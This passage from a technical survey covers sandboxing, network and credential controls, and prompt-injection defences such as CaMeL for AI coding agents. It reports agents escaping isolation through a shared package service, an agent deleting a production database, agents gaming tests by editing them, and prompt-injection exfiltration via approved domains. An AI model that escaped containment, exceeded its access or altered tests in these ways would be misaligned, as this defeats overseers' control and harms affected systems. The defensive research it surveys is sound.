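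According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 escaped their isolation with the help of a shared service inside the boundary that acted for them. They compromised the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as a failure to apply the principles fully. The designers had blocked direct connections, but the service could still make outside requests for the agents, which violated complete mediation. Agents in separate sandboxes could also exchange messages through the service, which violated secure information flow. Access meant for downloading packages gave the agents much wider access to the internet, which violated least privilege.

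The service was also a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. It had network access for its own work and used it on behalf of programs that had none. A component can have this weakness even if it contains no language model.

The researchers say the incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. This is fair, but it only partly answers the objection. Someone can usually name the principle that failed after a breach, but a designer has to find every indirect route beforehand, and a capable agent may need only one. The researchers concede that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

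Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small helps here, because a service that could only deliver approved packages would have far fewer functions to examine than a general one. The researchers also note that engineers can tighten explicit rules without losing earlier protection. If a new policy permits only a subset of what the old one did, and the enforcement still works, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model does not guarantee that earlier protections will remain.

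In a review of recent incidents, the Coalition for Secure AI found that agents had mostly used network access that someone had given them deliberately or left open by mistake, so most had not needed to defeat a sandbox. It also warns that sandboxes can contain flaws and may lack precise enough controls. For many organisations, correcting excessive permissions is probably more urgent than guarding against an unknown flaw in a virtual machine, though a company that tests models with strong hacking skills has to do both.

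### From a sentence to a system call

Even a perfect reference monitor needs the right policy. The user states the task in ordinary language, but the monitor checks operations such as opening a file or connecting to a server, so someone or something has to translate the task into rules about those operations.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to post a comment saying the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting site. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and block everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change. The system could clear the agent's context and derive a new policy from the new request, which is secure but loses useful information. If it keeps the context, text written by a stranger may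 influence the new policy.

Conventional software has layers that help translate a user's intentions into permissions. The kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which has more information about websites, controls which cookies to send to each one. An agent turns a sentence directly into commands, so there is often no intermediate layer where a rule about the user's intention would make sense.

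The coding example has the same difficulty. The developer wants the agent to correct the program, but the agent could also make the test pass by deleting the part of the test that fails. The kernel permits both changes because both are writes to files in the project folder. Forbidding all changes to tests would prevent this cheating, but it would also prevent a proper fix when the test itself is wrong.

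Rules based on command names have a related weakness, because several commands can have the same effect. Rashidi reports that the developers of ShellSieve, an automated testing tool, examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Lists of permitted commands can fail too. In one of the eleven attacks, Claude Code allowed a common network diagnostic command without approval, although the command could send data off the machine.

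A language model could write the policy, but then security would again depend on a model's judgement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a translation from natural-language instructions to a formal policy as correct if, in every situation the deployment can reach, the policy permits exactly the actions that the instructions permit.

Nobody can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data doesn't specify which files are sensitive. The researchers suggest defining such terms in advance and restricting how people write instructions, so that automated checks become more reliable. They also want translation methods that limit how far *P* can differ from *N*. All of this is still open research. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that every enforcement method assumed an honest policy author and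 that none addressed mistakes in writing the policy.

Researchers have narrowed the gap in particular settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the model first writes a program for the task, so that ordinary software can then analyse how the program would use data and tools. Another system, ceLLMate, controls agents that operate a web browser. It checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, which show what the agent is about to change more clearly than mouse clicks do. A rule about clicks would make little sense because the effect of a click depends on the page.

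These methods work best when each operation has a clear meaning. It is much easier to write a rule for a tool that only opens a pull request in one repository than for a shell that can run any command.

### The boundary for the failing test

For the running example, the boundary could look like this:

| Component | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's request | Trusted to set the task | The developer has the authority, but may make mistakes or fall for a trick |
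| Model and its tool calls | Untrusted | Anything in the context may have influenced them |
| Source files, test output and web pages | Untrusted | Other people may have written them |
| Project's settings and instructions for agents | Untrusted until the developer accepts them | They come with the repository |
| New package and its installation code | Untrusted | A stranger wrote code that will run on the machine |
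| Policy and the harness's permission settings | Trusted | They determine what the agent may do, so it must not be able to edit them |
| Part of the harness that checks and starts commands | Trusted | A flaw here could let a forbidden command run |
| Operating system and sandbox | Trusted | They enforce limits on files, network and processes |
| Proxy that filters network traffic | Trusted | It decides which outside requests may pass |
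| Package service | Trusted if it can reach places the agent cannot | It might use that access on the agent's behalf |
| Hosting site's permission checks | Trusted | They decide whether the agent's credential can merge or only propose a change |
| Pull request and the agent's closing message | Untrusted | The model wrote them |

A colleague who reviews an agent's pull request has the authority to accept it, but should not treat the agent's description as evidence that the change is safe. The colleague has to look at the change itself and at the test results, which also need some care because the agent could have edited the tests.

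The harness is the hardest component to place inside or outside the trust boundary. It contains the permission check, but it also reads model output, project settings and messages from add-ons, any of which might be hostile. Attackers have good reason to study it. Rashidi reports that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, which had a category for coding agents. The rules excluded attacks that only changed the model's output, so an entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use.

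A designer can reduce this risk by keeping the permission check small and separate from the rest of the harness. The operating system should also enforce the most important limits, so that a mistake in the harness does not remove them. For example, if the sandbox has no access to the file containing the developer's passwords, a command to read that file will fail even if the harness wrongly approves it.

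## Choosing where the code runs

Most sandboxes rely on the operating system's kernel to enforce the agent's limits, so a flaw in the kernel could remove them. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how many system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) reach the kernel of the machine hosting the sandbox.

### From process limits to virtual machines

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the agent's code as an ordinary process and has the host's kernel refuse some of its requests. macOS includes a framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files and network ports a process may use, seccomp filters its system calls, and bubblewrap gives it a limited view of the file system and network. The code can use the tools already on the developer's computer, which suits programming work, but every permitted system call still goes to the host's kernel. The set-up can also fail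 on Linux. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that some distributions restrict a kernel feature that Codex's bundled version of bubblewrap needs.

A container adds its own file system, process list and network. It usually starts from an image, a bundle of files containing a program and everything it depends on, so the agent gets the same tools on every machine. The container still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel bug is as dangerous as before. Containers also cause trouble if the agent has to start its own, for example to run a test database. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, sharing the host's Docker service with the agent would give the agent full access to the developer's environment.

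gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls and makes a narrower range of requests to the host. The host's kernel remains in the trusted computing base, but hostile code has fewer ways to reach it. The main drawback is compatibility. gVisor does not implement every system call, so it supports fewer programs than Docker, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes.

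Hostile code that takes over a virtual machine's own kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, start quickly because they simulate only a few devices. Amazon uses Firecracker microVMs to run its cloud customers' code.

Firecracker needs processor virtualisation features that many rented cloud machines lack because they are themselves virtual machines. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) puts the price of renting a physical machine at over $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine, although the physical machine is also much larger. On a developer's own computer, problems more often involve shared files. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) tested five microVM products on a Mac and found that none notified programs inside the microVM when a file changed on the host. A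 tool that reruns tests after every edit could therefore miss changes the developer makes on the host.

A full virtual machine simulates more of a computer and can run a complete desktop or a different operating system. It takes longer to boot, and its extra devices give an attacker more software to probe.

### How the kinds compare in tests

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for several kinds of sandbox. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured how much of the host's kernel each kind uses. They ran five products with default settings on one physical server with Linux 6.8. They imported two Python data libraries 100 times inside each product and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host.

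| Kind | Start-up time | Different system calls to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits (bubblewrap) | About 30 ms | Not measured |
| Container (Docker; runc for the system calls) | About 300 ms | 62 |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | About 200 ms | 41 |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | About 100 ms | 13 |

The start-up times are approximate, and Wang and Zheng describe test conditions only for Docker and their own sandbox. Firecracker starts faster than Docker on these figures, but Moore and Zenla, who sell a competing product, found that their virtual machine took 740 ms longer to start than Docker, which took 381 ms. The result depends partly on what counts as start-up, since a virtual machine with a bare kernel can't do much until its tools have loaded.

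Fewer system calls mean fewer routes into the host's kernel, but the count does not measure how many bugs those routes contain. Hostile code might also make system calls that importing two libraries does not.

Products of the same kind can differ a lot. Two other microVM engines, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun, made 8 and 25 different system calls. Firecracker's own filter limited it to 55 system calls whatever the code inside did, while the libkrun product, Microsandbox, had no such filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also ran 28 checks for information that could identify the host. The container revealed ten items, including the serial numbers of the server's disks. gVisor revealed two, the Cloud Hypervisor product one, and the other microVMs none.

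### What isolation costs in use

Start-up time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, the median coding task lasted 8.1 minutes. A single container that takes 300 ms to start would add less than 0.1% to that time, but starting a new one for each of 200 commands would add a minute.

Add-on tools show a similar pattern. *AgentBound* (2025) ran MCP servers in containers and found that this added roughly 150–300 ms to their startup time on macOS and up to 400 ms on Debian Linux, with little overhead afterwards.

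Fetching an image can take far longer than starting it. Sivaraman and colleagues measured a 17.4-second start, of which 15.0 seconds were spent downloading and unpacking the layer that held three Python packages, over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Keeping a large image on the machine avoids the download, but importing one of the packages from it still took 2.74–7.28 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of memory with the package already loaded, cut this to 0.29–0.42 seconds. Operators can prepare snapshots only for packages they expect agents to need.

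Once a sandbox is running, its overhead is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added about 2–5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower, while a model call took 500–3,000 ms. *Airlock* (2026) found that a more heavily isolated version of NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox increased the time spent on the local system by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but increased total time by only 7% because model calls took up most of the total. A large build, which reads many files and makes no model calls, would probably slow down more noticeably.

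### Sandlock

Agents may run dozens of short commands a minute on a developer's computer. Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock, released in May 2026, to confine each command without administrator rights or a container image. Wang works for Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock.

Sandlock fixes some rules before the command starts, such as which folders the command may read. It gives these to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them on its own. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to reach. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. To allow a connection, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the command cannot swap the address after the check. Sandlock refuses any request it cannot decide safely.

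The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a task. In the running example, installing the package requires the network but running the tests may not, so the harness could have Sandlock cut off the network as soon as the test program starts.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. It added about 5 ms to a trivial command, which finished 44 times faster than in Docker. The database program Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, but in Docker it reached only about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. Traffic that the supervisor had to check was slower, with a small message and its reply taking 55 microseconds instead of 20, but this delay is negligible next to the time a model call takes.

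Common tools such as Python, Node and pytest ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. Sandlock also passed all ten of its security checks, but these were simple tests of whether it allowed or refused a request, not attempts to break out. It doesn't protect against flaws in the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when potentially hostile customers share a machine.

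### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three of these kinds of isolation, partly because its products have different users. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and keeps files only for the session. Claude Code runs commands on the user's computer inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap, which allow writes only in the project folder and block the network by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine.

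| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast radius | The container on Anthropic's servers | The local project folder | The folders the user shares |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Low | Booting a full virtual machine |
| What it asks of the user | Nothing | To judge shell commands | Nothing |

The blast radius given for Claude Code is accurate for damage to files but too narrow for leaks, because the sandbox lets commands read files outside the project, and a command that also gets network access could send them elsewhere. On claude.ai, Anthropic is less concerned with the user's computer than with protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

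Anthropic concludes that isolation should depend on how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do. A developer can usually tell what a shell command deletes, so a sandbox that occasionally prompts for an exception may work. Many Cowork users can't tell, so they need a boundary that is always on. Anthropic also counts too much friction for experts as a failure.

The rule makes sense for exceptions, but developers cannot catch every risk by reading commands. A developer who approves a package installation sees one short command, but the package may run hundreds of lines of code that nobody has read. A developer also cannot spot a kernel flaw by reading the command that triggers it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends a separate kernel for coding agents, even though their users are developers. It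 describes gVisor as better than sharing the host's kernel directly but possibly weaker than full virtualisation.

NVIDIA's security team makes three controls mandatory: limits on network access, a block on writes outside the project folder, and a block on changes to the agent's configuration files. It does not require a separate kernel. The team wants the operating system to enforce the three controls because a harness can check a command but can't see what the programs started by that command do next. It also recommends putting hooks and local MCP servers in the sandbox, and regularly replacing long-lived sandboxes so that old code and secrets don't accumulate.

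### Building a sandbox for Codex on Windows

When Wiesen joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen looked at three features that Windows already offered, and rejected them all:

- **AppContainer** isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access. A coding agent may run Git, Python, build tools or any other program, so OpenAI could not draw up such a list.
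- **Windows Sandbox** is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It offers strong isolation, but the agent needs the developer's real files and tools, and Windows Home does not include the feature.
- **Integrity labels** rank files and processes by how much Windows trusts them, and stop a low-ranked process from changing a higher-ranked file. OpenAI could have given the agent and the project folder a low rank. But then every low-ranked process on the computer could have changed the project.

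OpenAI's first prototype needed no administrator rights. It created an artificial identity for the sandbox and gave that identity write access to the project folder. Codex ran each command with a token that made Windows check every write twice, once against the user's permissions and once against a short list of identities that included the artificial one. This controlled file writes well. The prototype also blocked writes to the folder where Git keeps its records, so an agent could edit the code but would need an exception to commit the change.

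The network limits were much weaker. Setting up Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, so the prototype instead changed settings that many programs read before connecting, to send their traffic to a dead address. It also placed dummy versions of some network tools ahead of the real ones. Git and most package installers then failed as intended, but any program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the limits "advisory" and notes that some harmless programs would also have bypassed them.

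OpenAI then required administrator rights during set-up so that it could use the firewall. It still had to block the agent's commands without blocking the developer's. Windows cannot apply a firewall rule to the artificial identity, and a rule against Python would also have affected the developer's Python programs. Codex now creates two extra user accounts. The firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one account but not the other, and Codex runs each command under the appropriate one. A program running under the blocked account cannot connect even if it ignores its network settings.

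This solution made the sandbox more complicated. The new accounts could not read many of the developer's files, so the setup program has to grant them access to several common folders, and granting it can be slow. Codex also needs a separate helper program to start commands under the new accounts.

### Choosing a product

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), a comparison for Kudelski Security, covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell, which isolate code in different ways. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox run microVMs. Nono uses Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), it works on Windows only through WSL2, which runs a Linux kernel. OpenShell combines Landlock with seccomp, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). It therefore shares the host's kernel when used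 on its own, although NVIDIA's security team recommends a separate kernel.

Security tests of such products are still limited. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two of TNG's own products against six kinds of attack. None blocked every attack, but TNG found each better than no sandbox.

Prasakis compared sandboxes for convenience, using 23 tests of features such as sharing files and keeping installed packages after a restart. Docker Sandboxes and his own product, SideKernel, each passed 19, and Microsandbox passed 12. He chose the tests himself, and they do not measure how hard a sandbox is to escape.

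Convenience affects safety if people avoid sandboxes that are hard to use. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, only 38% were using a sandbox and just over half had never tried one. Current and former users most often complained about networking and about having to set up their tools again. But most of those who had never used a sandbox said they had not considered it, so better features alone might not persuade them. Prasakis recruited respondents mainly through his own contacts, and a third worked in security, so they may not be typical of people who use coding agents.

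### Do established components hold up better?

Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held up in all its products, while the layers it built itself had flaws. Its most serious failure involved a proxy it had written, which let data leave through an approved address. Anthropic attributes the difference to the years that attackers and researchers have spent examining the established components.

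One company's incidents are weak evidence for a general rule. Anthropic only knows about the failures that someone found, and people may have looked harder at its new code because flaws there were easier to find. The proxy is also a doubtful example, because the mistake was in its policy, which every company has to write for itself. The policy approved the address, so an established proxy with the same policy would also have let the data through.

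OpenAI's work on Windows supports a modified version of the rule. No existing feature fitted, so OpenAI had to build its own sandbox. But the sandbox's improvised network settings failed, and the repair relied on user accounts and a firewall that Windows already had.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a new sandbox built around Firecracker, with about 25,600 lines of the project's own code controlling what enters and leaves. The project fixed all nine findings from automated tests that fed this code malformed input. This fits Anthropic's experience, but the project did not test Firecracker in the same way, so its results do not compare old code with new.

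Established components have flaws too. Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied five engines, four of which had published vulnerabilities. The fifth, libkrun, had none, but the researchers do not treat this as a sign of safety, because its developers run no public programme of automated testing and no academic study has examined it. Schneier also reports escapes from virtual machines.

Years of scrutiny only help users who install the resulting fixes. For the studied flaws that went through coordinated disclosure, the engines' developers generally had a fix ready on the day of the announcement. Products built on the engines were between 0 and at least 471 days behind. A company that uses an established component therefore also has to check which version its sandbox includes and who updates it.

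Using an established component for the boundary with the host's kernel is still sensible, since few companies could write a better one. That leaves them more time to review the parts they have to write themselves.

### Where to fix the failing test

The easiest choice for the developer is the process sandbox built into Codex or Claude Code. It starts almost instantly and works with the files and tools already on the computer. This sandbox is reasonable for a familiar project and a well-known package. But the package's installation code would run on the same kernel as the developer's other programs, and it may be able to read files outside the project. Since these sandboxes normally block the network, the developer also has to allow the download.

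A container makes sense if colleagues or the project's automated tests already use one, because the agent would then run the tests with the same tool versions. The developer should not choose a container mainly for security, since it also shares the host's kernel.

A local microVM gives better protection against an unfamiliar package, but the developer has to decide how to share the project with the agent. By default, Docker gives the agent direct access to the project folder, so the agent could change a build file or a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically). The developer might later run the changed file outside the sandbox without noticing. Docker's clone mode prevents this by giving the agent its own copy of the repository, from which the developer fetches the finished change. Even in clone mode, the agent can read everything in the original folder, including Git-ignored files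 that contain passwords.

The harness can also run outside the microVM. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes that keep Claude Code, Codex or another harness on the host and send every command to a Linux sandbox. The developer keeps the usual interface, and the sandbox can access only the folders and servers the developer allows. As with the revised version of Cowork, though, a flaw in the harness could affect the host directly.

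Running the agent on a remote server keeps its code off the developer's computer. This suits a company that runs many agents, because one team can maintain the images and install security fixes for everyone. The server needs a copy of the repository and the right tools, and the agent needs a way to return its work. If agents from different customers share a machine, each should have its own microVM.

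Ghosh's Tracekit Box does almost the same job this way, running each task in its own Firecracker microVM. The virtual machine has no network card, so every outside connection must go through a program on the host. The agent's change comes back as a patch, and the system checks each file before adding it to the project. This is much more separation than most developers need for one failing test, but it may be worth the effort for a company whose agents install unfamiliar packages all day unsupervised. The first version lacks some protections, including the extra confinement Firecracker offers for its own process on the host.

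## Granting access to files, networks and credentials

Any sandbox needs rules for which files, websites and accounts the agent may use. File and network limits depend on each other. Code can leak private data, such as the developer's passwords, only if it can both read the data and send it out. Anthropic says effective sandboxing needs both limits, partly because code that can change system files may be able to give itself network access.

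Both limits were missing in an exercise where a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into running a harmful prompt. Claude Code sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts.

### Reading, writing and deleting files

Coding agents usually get broad permission to read but narrow permission to write, because the compilers, libraries and settings a program needs may be anywhere on the computer, while the results of the work belong in one folder. The table compares the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* with those in Anthropic's current documentation.

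| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No, the user has to turn it on |
| What commands can read | Almost any file | Any file outside certain blocked folders |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds |
| What stays read-only in the working folder | Git's records and agent settings | Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files, and Git's hooks and settings |
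| Network | Off | Blocked until someone approves a domain |

The read-only exceptions are there because other programs may later run or obey those files.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. A user could therefore block commands from a folder that the file-reading tool can still open, or limit commands to three domains while the web tool reaches others. To isolate the commands and tools together, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

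Broad read access makes set-up easy but exposes secrets. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so the user has to list them or turn on a setting that blocks most reads outside the working folders. NVIDIA's security team considers network limits mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside the working folders. It allows exceptions for files the sandbox needs, ideally only while the sandbox starts.

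A virtual machine starts with none of the user's files, so the designer can add the few that the task needs instead of listing all those to hide. Making a folder from the host available inside a sandbox is known as mounting it. Docker lets users mount nothing at all, in which case the agent works on files that exist only in the sandbox. Cowork mounts the folder the user selects, in one of three modes:

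- **Read-only** lets the agent use a file but not change it. This suits reference material.
- **Read-write** lets the agent create, change and delete files. A coding agent normally needs this for its working copy.
- **Read-write-no-delete** lets the agent create and change files but not remove them. This guards against an overeager clean-up, though an agent that can rewrite a file can presumably still replace its contents, so the user needs a backup anyway.

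Read-only mode does nothing to prevent leaks, since an agent only has to read a password to send it elsewhere.

Links can also let an agent reach files outside a mounted folder. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, and Anthropic warns that software must follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed. Otherwise the check could approve a link that sits inside an allowed folder but points outside it. Docker's sandboxes don't follow symbolic links out of the shared folder, but they can't protect against hard links in the same way. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so if the project contains a hard link to a file elsewhere on the computer, the agent can change that file.

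### Approving network destinations

The safest default for network access is to refuse every connection that no rule permits. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a command has no direct network connection and can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list of approved domains, which starts empty. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect, whereas in OpenAI's first Windows prototype such a program could connect directly.

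The proxy also looks up the address behind each approved name and refuses names that lead only to certain local addresses, including one that cloud machines use to get information about themselves. Without this check, commands could use an outside domain to reach private services on the same machine.

Codex has separate settings for network access and filtering, and users could easily confuse them. Turning on network access gives commands unrestricted connections unless the user also enables the filtering proxy. Enabling only the proxy has no effect, because the network stays off.

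Anthropic and OpenAI also narrow access for particular tasks. In one Claude Code mode, each command can specify the extra domains it needs, and approval opens those domains only until the command ends. For its own developers, OpenAI (2026) approves expected destinations in advance, blocks a few outright and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. GitHub puts its Copilot cloud agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, and the firewall always permits the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub.

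Codex's cloud service gives set-up scripts full internet access and lets them use secrets to install what the project needs. Before the agent starts, the service removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the container from the internet. With that default, the agent has neither the secrets nor a way to send data out when it reads text that an attacker may have written.

This separation works best when the developer knows in advance what to install, but Sivaraman and colleagues found that agents often need more packages later. The separation also leaves the set-up phase exposed, because a hostile package could run its installation code while both the network and the secrets are available.

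Users can reconnect the agent to selected domains. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a ready-made list of 71 domains for common packages and tools, including GitHub, GitLab, Azure and Google, which do far more than distribute packages. Users can also limit the agent to request types that normally only fetch data. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a request can still carry information in its web address. The attack on ChatGPT's Mac app leaked conversations through the addresses of invisible images.

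### Data leaving through an approved domain

An approved domain can permit more than a product needs, as Anthropic learned when an outside researcher reported a flaw in Cowork. The allowlist included Anthropic's API because Cowork can't work without it. But the API also lets customers upload files, and anyone can open an account. Instructions hidden in a file made Claude upload other files from the user's folder to the attacker's account.

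The proxy approved the upload because it checked the destination but not whose account the request used. The virtual machine worked as designed, and nothing crossed its boundary except through the route Anthropic had opened.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that inspects API requests and passes only those carrying the token issued to that virtual machine, which blocks requests that use anyone else's key. The proxy also blocks a request option that could have made Anthropic's servers fetch data. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

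The company now treats adding a domain to the allowlist as approving every function the agent can reach there. Before allowing package downloads from a site, a designer has to check what else the site accepts, and from whose accounts. The package service in the Hugging Face incident raised the same problem because it could do more than deliver packages.

Anthropic could make this repair because it controls the API, the tokens and the virtual machine. A similar repair is harder for a company that approves access to GitHub, because its proxy would have to decrypt the traffic and parse GitHub's requests well enough to distinguish an upload to the developer's repository from one to a stranger's. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can check only the domain.

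### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Several products keep credentials on the host so that code in the sandbox can't leak them, and have a proxy add them to outgoing requests. Docker's sandboxes do this with keys for AI services, so code inside can call a service without having its key.

Claude Code can give commands a placeholder for each credential the user lists. A proxy decrypts the traffic to find the placeholder and replaces it with the real value when a request goes to an approved host. Unless the user specifies which hosts may receive a credential, the proxy will usually add it to requests for any approved domain, so the user should name the one service that needs it. Claude Code ignores placeholder rules in a project's own settings because a hostile project could otherwise use them to control where the credential is sent.

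Keeping a key outside the sandbox prevents code from copying it, but not necessarily from using it. Docker normally lets any process in the sandbox sign data or log in with the developer's SSH keys through a program on the host, where the keys stay. Many developers use these keys to reach servers and code-hosting sites, so what a process can do with them depends on the permissions of the accounts they unlock.

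NVIDIA recommends starting with no credentials and adding only those the current task needs. Ideally, a separate service would issue short-lived tokens on demand. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the operating system's password store and gives the virtual machine a single-session token with fewer permissions. A stolen token soon becomes useless, and the company can cancel it without locking out the user.

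Giving a token a short lifetime doesn't limit the damage an agent can do during the session. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only nine seconds, so a token without permission to delete would have prevented the loss, while one that expired after an hour would not.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions.

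Letting the agent use the developer's identity is simple because the company has no extra accounts to manage. The agent can't exceed the developer's permissions, but it may have almost all of them, and the hosting site's records will list the work of both under the developer's name. OpenAI ties its employees' Codex logins to a company workspace, which brings the agent's activity into the company's own logs.

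Giving an agent its own identity makes it easier to limit the agent, identify its actions and revoke its access. It can also create a confused deputy, a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In a hypothetical case from six agencies, a patching agent deleted firewall logs for an insider outside the privileged IT group.

The account an agent uses also affects code review. If a project requires approval from someone other than the author of a change, an agent with its own account could count as the author. The developer who requested the change could then approve it without a second person looking at it.

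Anthropic suggests that the answer may be to combine the agent's permissions with the user's. One version would allow an action only if both had permission for it. In the agencies' case, this would protect the firewall logs as long as the insider had no right to delete them. The rule is harder to apply when an agent works for several people or runs on a schedule with nobody present.

### Controlling data after access

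An access list determines whether an agent can read a file or contact a server, but not what the agent does with the file's contents. For example, an agent may need to read customer records to answer a question and send email to deliver the answer. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to email the records to a stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) cites this kind of leak as a reason to supplement a sandbox with checks on individual tool calls.

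Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label through any processing, and checks it before the data reaches a tool. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. A policy could then let the agent email a customer's records only to that customer's account manager. It could also block emails to addresses that came from an untrusted web page.

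### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea to agents. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs other programs one instruction at a time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the process:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a Python program that sets out the tool calls and the conditions for each.
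2. The interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns text, the interpreter stores the text in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.
3. If the task requires a model to read that text, for example to summarise it, the interpreter passes it to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy.

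Suppose a user asks a model to email a colleague a summary of meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program contains only one call to send email. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker might change it, but the policy can block the call because the address came from an untrusted source.

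With this design, untrusted text cannot affect the decision about what to do next. The trusted computing base includes the interpreter and the policy but not the quarantined model. The privileged model can still misinterpret the user's request.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with and without injected instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results for each area. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reran CaMeL to compare it with newer designs.

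| Source and set-up | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original results, o4-mini-high | 1 of 963 | 62.5–81.4%, depending on the area |
| Original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1.4–53.8%, depending on the area |
| *SecureClaw*, adapted version | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Slack tasks with policies | None | 4–6 of 21, depending on the model |
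| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Slack tasks without policies | None | 13–17 of 21, depending on the model |

CaMeL blocked nearly every attack in all these runs, but the number of completed tasks varied widely. The runs used different models and versions of CaMeL, so the rows don't all measure the same system.

Some models struggle to write the program that CaMeL requires. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 attack cases that ended safely but without finishing the task. In 4,706 of them, CaMeL stopped after at most two tool calls. The privileged model has to write a complete, valid program before seeing any results, whereas an ordinary agent can correct itself as it goes.

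For stronger models, the policies seem to reduce task completion more than the advance planning does. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, four 2026 models completed 13–17 Slack tasks when CaMeL ran without policies. The study's own system, ELBA, lets agents read data and change their plans, but completed only slightly more tasks without policies, 14–18. With policies on, CaMeL completed 4–6 tasks and ELBA 8–10. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

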